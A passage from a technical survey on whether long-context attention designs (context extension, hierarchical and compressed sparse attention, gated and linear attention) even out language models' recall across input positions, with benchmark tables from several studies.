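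Context extension can make performance nearly equal across positions, but the only evidence for this is an easy test. The model had to find a sentence about the best thing to do in San Francisco, hidden in a Paul Graham essay, and the prompt repeated that sentence's opening words.

Without training at the new length, the results are much worse. *SATFormer* (2026) trained several models on 4,000-token inputs and extended them with YaRN. A standard transformer's average accuracy on needles at depths of 25%, 50% and 75% fell from 68.0% at 4,000 tokens to 7.3% at 32,000. The average excludes the two ends of the input because models mostly failed at the start and benefited from recency at the end, which also indicates a large gap. DenseFormer, whose later layers can directly use the outputs of earlier ones, fell only from 71.3% to 59.3% with the same extension. Accuracy in a longer window therefore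 depends on more than the model's position encoding.

In tests by Tian, Zhu and colleagues, MrRoPE-Pro clearly outperformed YaRN beyond 96,000 tokens on needles at depths of 30% to 70%. Some of YaRN's losses at those lengths were therefore in the middle of the context, and MrRoPE-Pro partly repaired them by treating the in-between pairs differently. At 120,000 tokens, MrRoPE-Pro's recall was still over 85% at most depths.

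Wu, Zhao and Zheng (2024), in *An Efficient Recipe for Long Context Extension via Middle-Focused Positional Encoding*, tried to strengthen the middle through training. Their method, CREAM, trains on 4,000-token texts but skips some position numbers, so that the model encounters the long distances of a 32,000-token input. It chooses more of these numbers from the middle of the long range. An earlier method, PoSE, also skips numbers but does not favor the middle. The researchers applied both to Llama-2-7B and tested it on the key-value task from *Lost in the Middle*, with 140 pairs and 500 trials at each position. Accuracy, in percent, was:

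| Extension and training | First pair | 25% | Middle | 75% | Last pair | Positional gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation, PoSE | 95.2 | 8.2 | 7.6 | 13.8 | 18.6 | 87.6 |
| Interpolation, CREAM | 96.6 | 19.8 | 23.4 | 31.0 | 26.2 | 76.8 |
| YaRN, PoSE | 91.8 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 18.8 | 91.2 |
| YaRN, CREAM | 99.4 | 8.0 | 5.8 | 43.8 | 69.2 | 93.6 |

With YaRN, CREAM raised the average from 24.4% to 45.2%, but the positional gap grew slightly because most of the improvement was in the second half of the list. The experiment can't show that extension caused the gap, since the lists were too long for the original model's window. They also filled less than half of the new window, and Veseli and colleagues found that the shape of the curve changes as the window fills.

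### Changing only the position numbers

Zehle and Aßenmacher (2026), in *Can Calibration of Positional Encodings Enhance Long Context Utilization?*, tested whether position numbers contribute to the gap in models that already have long windows. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-14B, which both accept 128,000 tokens, and changed the numbers that go into the rotary encoding. The weights and the order of the text stayed the same. Rotary encoding was the only type they calibrated, and they tried three ways of spacing out the passages in an input:

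- Moses adds one gap of 10,000 position numbers between the first and second halves of the passages.
- Hourglass adds a gap after each passage, from about 5 near the ends of the list to 1,000 in the middle.
- Decay begins with gaps of just under 1,000 and makes each one 5% smaller than the last.

The main test followed the 2023 study, with one answer passage among 100, or about 16,000 tokens in total. Each figure below is the average accuracy, in percent, over three runs of 500 questions, with Llama-3.3-70B judging the answers:

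| Model | Position numbers | Start | 20% | Middle | 80% | End | Positional gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Unchanged | 27.5 | 31.5 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 44.5 | 17.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Moses | 50.1 | 50.7 | 50.9 | 50.1 | 52.1 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Decay | 47.8 | 50.1 | 51.5 | 49.1 | 53.1 | 5.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hourglass | 42.2 | 45.8 | 50.6 | 53.9 | 56.7 | 14.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | Unchanged | 56.9 | 50.9 | 53.1 | 51.9 | 56.6 | 5.9 |
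| Qwen-2.5-14B | Moses | 54.4 | 51.4 | 51.9 | 52.3 | 55.1 | 3.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | Decay | 55.1 | 49.7 | 50.2 | 52.6 | 56.1 | 6.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | Hourglass | 40.5 | 38.4 | 47.5 | 49.9 | 55.5 | 17.1 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, all three methods raised recall in the middle by 17 to 18 points. Moses and Decay also removed most of the recency bias. The last position's lead over the first fell from 17 points to 2 with Moses and 5 with Decay. Hourglass improved recall at every position but only reduced that lead to 14 points.

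Qwen-2.5-14B did not benefit in the same way. Its recall in the middle fell by 1 to 6 points, and Hourglass introduced a strong recency bias. Moses narrowed its gap slightly according to the judge, but widened it from 10.9 to 13.1 points when the researchers checked whether the reply contained the expected words.

The Llama result is hard to explain by simple decay with distance. Moses places the first half of the passages 10,000 positions further from the question, yet accuracy for the first passage rose by almost 23 points. Zehle and Aßenmacher suggest that Decay brings early passages relatively closer to the question, but rotary encoding depends on actual distance, which every added gap increases. Their software also marks passage boundaries with otherwise unused tokens. Marking boundaries can itself shift attention, so the comparison isolates the effect of the position numbers only if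 the unchanged inputs had the same markers.

The benefits also depended on the task. On questions that required combining two facts among 8,000 tokens of distracting text, Moses raised Qwen's accuracy from 25.3% to 38.3% but lowered Llama's from 12.5% to 10.8%. With no distracting text, Hourglass cut Llama's accuracy from 34.5% to 16.4% and Qwen's from 68.1% to 54.8%. The researchers did not tune the gap sizes, so better settings may exist, but a developer would have to find them for each model and avoid applying them to short inputs.

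## Does hierarchical attention even out recall?

Hierarchical attention reduces dilution because each new token competes for attention with a few thousand others instead of up to a million. However, it doesn't change the causal mask or the training data, and it adds a step at which a model can miss a fact entirely. There is little evidence that it evens out recall, and the one well-known model of this kind with published results by depth still recalls facts better at some positions than at others.

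Developers adopt these designs mainly to save memory and computing time. At one million tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs about a quarter of the computation per token and a tenth of the KV cache that its predecessor needs, according to DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Some designs use summaries to choose blocks of text and then read the original tokens in those blocks. Others compress the distant text and read only the compressed version.

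### Reading selected blocks in full

Woernle, Fedosov and Grinenko (2026), in *Hierarchical Global Attention*, describe a method (HGA) that changes the attention of an existing model without retraining it. The researchers, who work at BMW Group, wanted to run a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a graphics card with 32 GB of memory. The model's weights nearly fill the card, so HGA keeps most of the KV cache in the computer's main memory and fetches only what each step needs:

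- It divides the input into chunks of 64 tokens and combines the keys in each chunk into one summary key.
- It scores each summary key against the current query and picks the 16 best chunks.
- It runs ordinary attention over the original tokens in those chunks, plus a few chunks that it always reads.

The model always reads the first two chunks, the eight most recent complete ones and the one in progress. An input of 65,536 tokens has 1,024 chunks, so the model selects up to 16 of the remaining 1,013 or so. It therefore reads at most 27 chunks at each step, or 1,728 tokens, which is 2.6% of the input. By the dilution formula, a token that outscores all others by the same margin needs a lead of 7.5 points to get half the attention weight, compared with 11.1 points if the model read the whole input.

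The design therefore still favors the two ends of the input. The model always reads 11 chunks there, which make up about 1% of the input. It reads any other chunk only if that chunk is relevant enough to be selected, whether it is at depth 0.3 or 0.7.

Distance can still influence that competition, because the keys keep their original position numbers. Fu, Wang and Li (2026) point out in *Scaling Parameter and Context in Attention* that selecting fewer tokens does not shorten the distances between them. Selecting 1,728 tokens from a very long input can still produce rotary angles that did not occur in training. Their design sends each token to only some of the attention heads, and each head can renumber the tokens it receives.

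Hierarchical Sparse Attention uses no position numbers. *Random Long-Context Access for Mamba via Hardware-aligned Hierarchical Sparse Attention* (Hu, Leng and colleagues, 2025) adds it to Mamba, a recurrent network that compresses what it has read into a fixed-size state. For each token, the model selects a fixed number of earlier chunks, attends to the tokens in each one separately and combines the results. Training adjusts each chunk's weight according to how much the chunk helps predict the next token, so the model learns directly which chunks are useful.

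The way it combines the chunks favors recent text. Starting with the most recent of the selected chunks, each takes a share of whatever weight is left:

wₖ = βₖ × (1 − β₁) × (1 − β₂) × … × (1 − βₖ₋₁)

Here β = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s is the chunk's relevance score. If eight chunks all score 0, β is 0.5 for each, so each chunk gets half of the weight left over from the more recent ones. The most recent chunk gets 50% of the total weight and the most distant gets 0.4%.

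Relevance can overcome this preference. If the most distant chunk scores 4, it gets 86% of the weight when the seven others score −4, but only 0.8% when they score 0. The design therefore puts early text at a disadvantage mainly when later text also looks somewhat relevant, as when a contract amends a clause and the user asks about the original wording.

*Recursive Sparse Attention* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes RecSA, a method that uses several levels of summaries. Every 16 tokens get a summary, every 16 summaries get a higher-level summary, and so on until the top level has at most 4,096 summaries. In an input of 1,048,576 tokens, each top-level summary covers 256 tokens. The model selects 256 of these summaries and expands them into 4,096 lower-level summaries of 16 tokens each. It then selects 256 of those and reads the 4,096 original tokens they cover.

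RecSA keeps the summaries of unopened blocks in the same softmax as the original tokens, so a query attends to at most 4,096 + 2 × 3,840 = 11,776 items, or 1.1% of the input. Only the block of up to 16 tokens that contains the current token is always open, so RecSA gives the two ends of the input much less of a built-in advantage than HGA does.

It also renumbers each item by its place in the list of candidates, so no distance exceeds 4,095 however long the input is. This preserves the order of the text but not the actual distances.

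A small network computes the summary keys, and Wang and colleagues trained it to reproduce how much attention the original model gave each block. The network could do this partly by learning which places in the list usually receive attention, whatever text they contain, so the researchers penalized changes that shifted all the summary keys in the same direction. Removing only the penalty lowered the average RULER score at 524,288 tokens from 55.5% to 45.3%. Even with the penalty, the network may give too little attention to relevant text in the middle if the original model does.

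### Compressing distant text

Most layers of the DeepSeek-V4 models alternate between two kinds of compressed attention. Compressed Sparse Attention turns every 4 tokens into one entry in the KV cache. Each entry also draws on the previous 4 tokens, with learned weights, so neighboring entries overlap. A small scoring network called an indexer then selects the 1,024 highest-scoring entries in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, or 512 in the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The layer reads the selected entries but not the original tokens they were made from.

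Heavily Compressed Attention compresses every 128 tokens into one entry and attends to all the entries, of which there are 8,192 in a text of 1,048,576 tokens. Compressed Sparse Attention has one entry for every four tokens, or 262,144 at that length, and the larger model attends to 0.4% of them. The model therefore covers the whole text coarsely and a few parts of it in more detail.

Both kinds of layer also attend to the 128 most recent tokens in uncompressed form. Without this sliding window, a token could not attend to earlier tokens in its own block, because it can attend only to compressed blocks that are already complete. The window also helps because recent tokens tend to matter most for predicting the next one. The model therefore always processes the end of the input in full detail and everything earlier in compressed form.

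*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a later model that drops Heavily Compressed Attention. The model's first two layers read only the sliding window. The remaining 18 layers in the first half turn every 2 tokens into one entry, and the 20 layers in the second half don't merge tokens. The model saves memory mainly by storing numbers at lower precision and sharing caches between layers. Layers also share selections, so only 8 of the 38 layers that read distant text make their own.

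In the second half, a hierarchical indexer narrows the search. The first layer scores every token, divides the input into blocks of 8 and gives each block the score of its best token. The 2,048 best blocks form a pool of 16,384 tokens. The four later layers that make a new selection each choose 512 tokens from this pool, and the other layers reuse an earlier choice. In an input of 1,048,576 tokens, about 98% of the text is outside the pool, and no layer in the second half can read it directly unless it falls within the sliding window. Information from that text can still reach these layers through the first half.

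| Design | What it selects | Distant text it reads | Text it always reads in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| HGA, Qwen3 version | 16 chunks of 64 tokens | Original tokens | First 128 tokens, last 512 and current chunk |
| Hierarchical Sparse Attention | A fixed number of chunks | Tokens, encoded chunk by chunk | None |
| RecSA | 256 blocks at each level | Up to 4,096 original tokens and summaries of the rest | Current block of up to 16 tokens |
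| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Compressed Sparse Attention | 1,024 entries | 4 tokens per entry | Last 128 tokens |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Heavily Compressed Attention | No selection | 128 tokens per entry | Last 128 tokens |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, second half | 512 tokens | Uncompressed entries | Last 128 tokens |

### Blocks that the model never selects

Hierarchical attention can fail because the model never selects the chunk that contains the needed fact. Suppose the model selects 16 chunks of 64 tokens each, ranking them by their tokens' average score against the query. If one token in a chunk scores 10 and the other 63 score 0, the chunk's average is only about 0.16. Sixteen chunks whose tokens all score 0.2 would be selected instead, even if none of them contains anything useful.

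With 65,536 tokens, full attention would give the relevant token 25% of the weight. HGA would give it about 92% if it selected the token's chunk, and none otherwise.

The text most at risk of being left out is a short fact surrounded by unrelated material, such as one sentence about a penalty in a page about delivery dates. Text is also at risk when many other blocks resemble it, and an attacker could add such blocks. A standing rule may be left out because nothing in the user's request resembles it.

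How a design scores its blocks strongly affects which ones it selects. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scores each block by its highest-scoring token, so the relevant block in the example would score 10 and easily be selected. But its first layer has to score every token to do this, which is the computation that summaries are meant to avoid. Wang and colleagues explain that no summary can be perfect, because a block's true importance depends on the sum of the exponentials of all its token scores, and a single key can't reproduce that sum for every possible query.

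They also trained a model with MoBA, an earlier method that selects blocks by scoring the average of each block's keys. At 131,072 tokens, this model found 98% of needles in RULER's easiest task, which uses repetitive filler, but only 14% when the filler was ordinary web text. A full-attention model with the same training data and context-extension method found 98% even in web text. A needle test with repetitive filler can therefore miss a severe failure in block selection.

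In RecSA's own results, accuracy depends heavily on the number of blocks selected. In RULER's hardest retrieval task, the filler is entirely other key-value pairs, so every block looks much like the right one. At 131,072 tokens, RecSA scored 12.5% when it selected 128 blocks at each level, 37.5% with 256 and 67.9% with 512. The two versions with full attention both scored 41.1%. Missed blocks probably caused many of RecSA's errors at the smaller settings, since selecting more blocks corrected them.

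A model can still find the evidence if one selection misses it, because it can select more than once. HGA can choose different chunks for each of 4 key-value heads in each of 48 layers, which allows 192 choices. Wang and colleagues checked how often the summary of a block containing the needed evidence ranked in the top eighth, the share RecSA selects from the top level at 524,288 tokens. In 28 samples of 131,072 tokens, this happened for 62.5% of queries. The model still scored above 90% on six of the seven tasks the samples came from, so evidently not every head in every layer has to find the evidence.

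Sharing selections removes some of this protection. In Hierarchical Sparse Attention, the model selects chunks once and all later layers reuse them. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the first selection in the second half limits all the others. If the needed text scores poorly at that point, later layers cannot recover it.

### Details lost in compression

A model can also read the right entry and still miss a detail that the entry did not preserve. When 128 tokens share one entry, it might preserve that a paragraph concerns an invoice from March but not the invoice number. Text in which every character matters, such as account numbers, passwords and random identifiers, is therefore the most vulnerable. A "not" that reverses the meaning of a long sentence may also be at risk, because it is only one token out of 128.

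DeepSeek-V4's other layers merge only 4 tokens at a time, so they can recover some of this detail, but only for the entries they select. A long list of serial numbers presents both difficulties, because the entries look alike and the exact characters matter.

RecSA loses detail only in the blocks it doesn't open, and the summaries of those blocks still help with questions about the text as a whole. Wang and colleagues trained a version without these summaries. At 524,288 tokens, it scored 43.5% on a task that asks for the most common words, compared with 57% for the full version. It scored slightly higher than the full version at finding several separate facts (96.2% against 92.5%), but this difference means little with only 20 samples per task. The summaries seem to preserve what a text is generally about better than particular facts.

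### Results by length

In HGA's needle test, Woernle and colleagues hid a fact at depths of 25%, 50% and 75% in about 65,600 tokens of filler, and the model found it every time. All three positions were in the part of the input where the model has to select among chunks, so the test did examine selection. But they ran only one trial at each depth. A model that finds half of such facts would succeed in all three trials one time in eight, and the 95% Wilson interval for the tested model's success rate is 44% to 100%.

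The needle test also used different settings from the worked example. The model picked 20 chunks, divided them into groups of 16 tokens and read the best 32 groups, or 512 tokens from the middle. The researchers don't report the same test with full attention. The model took 16 to 22 minutes to produce its first token in each trial, which may explain why there were so few trials.

Woernle and colleagues' other main result is that HGA predicts text almost as well as full attention. At 65,536 tokens, reading about 3% of the input raised the prediction loss from 2.243 to 2.258, equivalent to a 1.5% rise in perplexity. As with context extension, good prediction is weak evidence of good recall, especially since HGA always reads the most recent text. They suggest that the remaining difference in loss comes mainly from position encoding, not selection. That seems doubtful, since at 32,768 tokens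 the difference fell from 0.023 to 0.010 when the model read four times as much of the same input.

Hu and colleagues report perfect recall of a number hidden in 64 million tokens, after training on inputs of only 4,000. This is strong evidence that selection can work far beyond the training length. The test is less informative about the built-in preference for recent chunks, because the number is hidden in irrelevant filler. The more recent chunks can all receive low scores, leaving almost all the weight for the right one.

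Wang and colleagues provide the best comparison with full attention. They adapted one model, Qwen3-4B, to several kinds of attention, using the same training sequences of 32,768 tokens in the same order. They then extended the other models with YaRN or with DCA, a method that reuses position numbers from the training range. The table shows average scores on RULER's 13 tasks, in percent:

| Input length (tokens) | Full attention, YaRN | Full attention, DCA | Selected blocks (MoBA), DCA | Selected tokens (DSA), DCA | RecSA |
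|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 94.5 | 94.6 | 81.8 | 95.2 | 94.7 |
| 131,072 | 80.0 | 78.5 | 37.9 | 77.5 | 83.3 |
| 262,144 | 48.3 | 68.4 | 23.8 | 65.7 | 75.9 |
| 524,288 | 3.6 | 58.0 | 18.1 | 55.2 | 69.7 |
| 1 million | 1.6 | 40.0 | 12.5 | 36.8 | 60.5 |
| 2 million | 1.1 | 27.6 | 7.2 | 22.6 | 49.3 |

At the training length, RecSA and full attention did equally well. RecSA's advantage appeared as inputs grew, reaching about 20 points at one million tokens. Each task had only 16 samples at that length, but a difference of this size across 13 tasks is unlikely to be due to chance.

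Selection alone doesn't explain the advantage. DSA, an earlier DeepSeek method that selects individual tokens, attended to the same number of items as RecSA and did no better than full attention with DCA. Position numbers also mattered a great deal. When Wang and colleagues trained RecSA with ordinary rotary positions and extended it with YaRN, its score fell from 66.2% at 131,072 tokens to 1.9% at one million. This supports Fu and colleagues' warning that selecting tokens doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar distances.

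None of the models were trained on million-token inputs, so these results don't show that RecSA would beat full attention in a model that was. RecSA's advantage was also much smaller on multiple-choice questions about whole novels, where it scored 66.8% and full attention with DCA scored 62.4%, a small difference for a test with 229 questions.

DeepSeek trained its models on inputs of up to a million tokens. At that length, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 83.5% on MRCR, between Gemini 3.1 Pro (76.3%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (92.9%), both since replaced by newer models. Its retrieval was stable up to 128,000 tokens and visibly worse beyond that. The share of compressed entries that the model selects falls from 3.1% at 131,072 tokens to 0.4% at a million, so missed entries could have contributed to the decline. But scores on long inputs also fall in models with full attention, and DeepSeek doesn't report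 results for a full-attention version of its model for comparison.

Reasoning affected scores more than the choice among these models did. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored only 44.7% on the same test without reasoning. Bansal and colleagues found that reasoning hardly helped small models with their longest inputs, but DeepSeek's result suggests that this limit doesn't apply to all models. A model that reasons can select different text for each new token it writes, which gives it many chances to find what it missed at first. However, MRCR also requires counting similar requests, and reasoning may help with that without improving retrieval.

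The available comparison of base models doesn't test DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's hierarchical indexer, because DeepSeek introduced the indexer's restricted pool only after the base-model stage of training. In that comparison, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 45.2% on LongBench v2, about the same as DeepSeek-V4-Flash (44.7%) and below DeepSeek-V4-Pro (51.5%).

### Selecting evidence before answering

UNREAL, the method that sharply raised accuracy on NoLiMa, selects text before the model starts to answer, instead of inside each attention layer. It splits the input into chunks of about 140 tokens and has the language model encode each one separately. It then adds a few learned vectors after the question and uses the model's internal states at those positions as search queries. To score a chunk, it matches each query vector with the most similar token in the chunk and adds up the similarities. The same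 model then answers the question using the original text of the highest-scoring chunks.

The model encodes every chunk separately, so a chunk gets the same score at the start of the input as in the middle. With the same competing chunks, depth can't affect whether UNREAL selects it. The causal mask also can't favor early chunks at this stage. Position can still matter when the model reads the selected chunks, but they form a much shorter input. Of the designs in this section, UNREAL therefore has the strongest theoretical case for even recall.

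The disadvantage is that a chunk is separated from the text around it. A sentence such as "This limit does not apply to the second party" may be impossible to match with a question if the definition of the limit is in another chunk. This is less of a problem for HGA and DeepSeek's designs, because the model processes each token in the context of earlier text before it scores anything.

Kinderman, Ginsburg and colleagues, who developed UNREAL, found that accuracy on NoLiMa first rose as UNREAL selected more chunks, because the evidence was more often among them, and then fell as more distractors came in too. The benefit was modest on ordinary questions about long documents. On LV-Eval, a question-answering benchmark, UNREAL raised the score from 49.97% to 54.66% at 256,000 words. This required no training on long inputs, only training the added parts to find evidence. The published results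 compare input lengths but not evidence depths, so the theoretical case for even recall remains untested.

### What is known about depth

Researchers would have to train two models on the same data, one with hierarchical and one with full attention, and compare their recall curves to show whether hierarchical attention evens out recall. None of the experiments above does this. Woernle and colleagues report results at three depths but don't compare them with full attention. Wang and colleagues make a fair comparison with full attention, but they average over depths. RecSA's average of 60.5% at one million tokens is consistent with almost any positional gap.

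The closest evidence comes from the mathematics tests in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*. Among unanswered problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 32 points in the middle at 8,000 tokens and 18 at 64,000, so hierarchical attention didn't remove the gap. The other three newer models lost more at 64,000 tokens, but they differ from DeepSeek-V4-Pro in too many ways to credit its attention design with the difference.

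Missed selections are probably not the main reason for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's gap. Its Compressed Sparse Attention layers select about half of all entries at 8,000 tokens and about 6% at 64,000, so missed selections should have widened the gap as length increased, but it didn't grow. The sliding window may have contributed, since a short problem at the very end fits within the last 128 tokens, which the model can always attend to in full. But the models in that study often solved one of the surrounding problems instead of the target, and better access to the middle of the input would not necessarily prevent that.

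## Do gated, linear and hybrid attention even out recall?

A gate on the attention output can almost eliminate attention sinks, and linear attention greatly reduces the memory that long inputs need, but there is little evidence that either makes recall more even across positions. Most studies measure only attention sinks and average recall, and neither shows whether recall is even. Hybrid models, which combine linear layers with a few layers of ordinary attention, have done well at every depth only on easy needle tests.

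### Why sinks form and how a gate removes them

Softmax weights add up to one, so an attention head has to place them somewhere even when no token is useful. The first token is a convenient place because every later token can attend to it. If the first token's value vector is small, a head that puts most of its weight there adds almost nothing to the model's computation.

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the model's first-token sink to a learned bias in the queries, the first layer's processing of the position encoding, and the structure of the key matrix. Disrupting any of these weakened, removed or moved the sink. Models without position encodings also form sinks, so there must be other ways to produce one.

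A gate gives the head a direct way to contribute nothing. If o is the head's usual output and x is the vector of the token that is attending, the gated output is

o′ = o ⊙ σ(xW)

where W is a learned matrix, ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, and σ turns each number into one between 0 and 1. When the gate's entries are all 0.02, the head passes on only 2% of its output, so it no longer needs a harmless token to attend to.

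Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 variants of this idea. The table shows results for models with 15 billion parameters, trained on 400 billion tokens:

| Gate | Average gate value | Attention on the first token (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.7 |
| Separate value for each entry of each head's output | 0.116 | 4.8 |
| One value per head | 0.172 | 7.3 |
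| Same values for all heads | 0.271 | 30.1 |
| Applied to the value vectors before attention | 0.221 | 29.7 |
| Same values for every input | 0.335 | 36.4 |
| Restricted to between 0.5 and 1 | 0.653 | 45.1 |

The gate in the last row cannot close more than halfway, and it leaves the sink almost intact. This supports the idea that sinks serve to keep heads from contributing.

If the other tokens keep their relative shares of attention, removing the sink increases each one's weight by a factor of only 0.952 / 0.533 ≈ 1.8. Lengthening the input from 128,000 to about 229,000 tokens would cancel this gain by spreading attention over more tokens. The heads with the largest sinks may also be the ones that had no useful tokens to attend to.

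The gate can't directly favor the middle of the input either. It acts after the softmax and multiplies every token's contribution to a head's output by the same values, so a token with twice the attention weight of another still has twice the weight. A model could learn to open the gates of heads that attend to the middle, but the design doesn't require it to.

### What the gate does for average recall

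Qiu and colleagues tested longer inputs with models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. They raised the rotary base, trained for another 80 billion tokens on inputs of 32,000 tokens, and then used YaRN to extend the window to 128,000. Average RULER scores, in percent, were:

| Model | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate, before YaRN | 88.9 | 83.2 | 79.5 | – | – |
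| Gate, before YaRN | 90.6 | 84.6 | 79.8 | – | – |
| No gate, after YaRN | 82.9 | 61.2 | 37.9 | 37.5 | 31.7 |
| Gate, after YaRN | 88.1 | 76.7 | 72.9 | 66.6 | 58.8 |

At 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 27 points higher than the ungated one. But at 32,000 tokens, the gate made almost no difference before YaRN was applied and a 35-point difference afterward. The gate therefore seems to have protected the model from YaRN's side effects more than it helped with long inputs in general. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the ungated model relied on sinks to distribute its attention and couldn't adapt when the rotary angles changed. The gate might help much less in a model trained on inputs of 128,000 tokens.

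When Salvatore, Wang and Zhang disabled the layers with strong sinks, their models recalled lists less well, which left open whether a model trained without such sinks would also recall less. In the scores before YaRN, the gated model recalled as much as the ungated one within its training length, so a model that learns without large sinks doesn't seem to need them.

Much larger models now use gates. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 688 billion parameters that had a gate on each attention head throughout pretraining. Qiu and colleagues don't report recall by depth, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the gate changed the positional gap.

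### A small test of sinks and position

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* introduces SinkProbe, a set of tests that measures sinks and recall by depth in the same models. The researchers trained four kinds of model with about one million parameters each, using three random seeds per kind. They trained the models on 96-token inputs and tested them on inputs of up to 768 tokens. Each input contained four key-value pairs, and the model had to return the value for a given key, so picking one of the four values at random would score 25%.

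Changing only the training objective gave the clearest result. A model with ordinary attention put 31.6% of its attention on the first token when it was trained to predict the next token at every position as well as answer the question, and 4.9% when it was trained only to answer the question. Recall was 32.0% with the broader objective and 33.3% with the narrower one. All three runs with the narrower objective put less attention on the first token than all three with the broader one, which would happen by chance one time in 20.

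A sink probably needs both a softmax and many positions where a head has nothing to read. The researchers' conclusion that the objective produces the sink and the architecture does not is too strong, because Qiu and colleagues removed the sink by changing the architecture. Developers also can't easily use the researchers' result, because language models learn by predicting the next token at every position. The evidence that recall didn't change is weak too, because both models scored only seven or eight points above the 25% level and the difference between them has a margin of error of about seven points.

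The comparison of architectures was inconclusive. Average attention on the first token was 31.6% without a gate and 26.1% with one, but the three ungated runs ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%. The gate also stayed mostly open, with an average value of 0.686 compared with 0.116 in the model trained by Qiu and colleagues, so the experiment didn't really test what a working gate does.

The hybrid model recalled 6.0% of values, below the 8.3% expected from guessing among the 12 possible values. The researchers blame the failure on having left out the delta rule, which the next part explains. The hybrid's recency gap was only 1.5 points, but this can't be used to judge hybrids, because a model that guesses will do equally badly at every depth.

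Only the two models with ordinary attention, one of them gated, provide evidence about position. Without a gate, the recency gap was −10.9 points at 96 tokens and +15.2 at 768, although the first figure varied widely between seeds. The researchers say that the gated model had a smaller sink but a steeper recall curve at 768 tokens, rising from about 22% in the first tenth of the input to 50% in the last. However, their results by quarter show almost the same recall in the first quarter (35.7%) and the last (35.9%). This comparison doesn't establish that sinks and positional bias are separate problems, though it is reasonable to treat them that way.

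### How a fixed-size state forgets

Ordinary attention stores a key and a value for every earlier token. Linear attention combines them into a matrix of fixed size, called the state. In the simplest version, each token adds its key k and value v to the state S, and a query q reads from it:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ

oₜ = Sₜᵀqₜ

The output is the sum of all stored values, each multiplied by how closely its key matches the query. If all the keys are at right angles to one another, a query that matches one key returns exactly that key's value. But if each key has 128 entries, at most 128 keys can be at right angles to one another. Beyond that, keys overlap and the query returns a mixture of values. With random keys and values of length one, the unwanted part of the mixture is as large as the right value when there are 128 other tokens, and 32 times as large when there are 131,072.

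One remedy is to let old entries decay. The model multiplies the state by a number α, between 0 and 1, before each new token, so a token r places back keeps αʳ of its strength. With a constant α of 0.999, 37% remains after 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% after 10,000. This reduces interference but strongly favors recent text. Newer designs calculate α from each token, so the model can learn to keep the state almost unchanged while it processes unimportant text.

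The other remedy is the delta rule. Before writing, the model checks what the state already returns for the new key and stores only the difference. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes Gated DeltaNet, which combines the delta rule with decay. In the notation above, its update is

Sₜ = αSₜ₋₁ + βkₜ(vₜ − αSₜ₋₁ᵀkₜ)ᵀ

where β sets the strength of the write. If β is 1 and the key has length one, reading with the same key immediately afterwards returns exactly the new value. For example, if a contract sets a notice period of 30 days and an amendment changes it to 60, the delta rule can replace the first figure with the second. The simplest version would return a mixture of the two.

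The delta rule can also favor late text when keys are similar but not identical. Suppose the model stores v₁ and then v₂, their keys have a cosine similarity of 0.5, β is 1 and there is no decay. Reading with the second key returns v₂ exactly, but reading with the first returns 0.75v₁ + 0.5v₂, because the later write changed what the first key retrieves.

Decay in Gated DeltaNet also weakens the whole state at once, including facts the model will need. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), from Moonshot AI, gives each row of the state its own decay rate. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, each head has a state of 128 by 128 numbers, and therefore 128 rates. Fast-fading rows can record how recently something appeared, and slow-fading rows can keep its content.

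### Why linear models miss facts they have room for

Any fixed-size state must eventually lose information, because a finite set of numbers can't distinguish between an unlimited number of texts. But storage capacity may not be the main limit at current lengths. Kimi K3, Moonshot's largest model, has 69 linear layers with 96 heads each, whose states hold about 108 million numbers in total. At 16 bits per number, that is 1.7 billion bits, whereas a million tokens from the model's vocabulary of 160,000 word pieces contain at most about 18 million bits. The harder problem is storing the right facts in a form that a later query can retrieve.

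Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, studied this problem in two Mamba-2 models with 7.3 and 8 billion parameters. The models read a name, then a phone book, and had to give that person's number. They needed to remember only one entry, but their accuracy still fell as the phone book grew.

Putting a word such as "target" in front of the right entry more than doubled the larger model's accuracy on long phone books. Mamba's gates control how strongly it writes each token into its state. Copying the gate values for the right number's ten digits from the marked version to the unmarked one improved accuracy nearly as much. Increasing those values further made accuracy almost perfect, so the state had enough room for the number.

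The model had identified the right entry too late. Without the marker, the digits' vectors took nearly ten layers to clearly encode their relevance, and the gates took several more to respond. By then, the information had already passed many of the layers that matter most for storing it. Putting the question first was enough for GPT-3.5-Turbo in the 2023 key-value test, but Yarden and colleagues show that it is not enough for Mamba. The task is harder still when the question comes last, because the model has to select what to store before it has processed the question.

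Training can improve this kind of recall. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) reports needle tests at 2,000 tokens. On the third of four tests, a softmax model scored between 69% and 99% across four conditions, and a KDA model with the usual training scored between 5% and 97%. The best of the KDA runs trained differently scored between 85% and 100%. KDA could therefore support much better recall than its usual training produced, at least at this short length.

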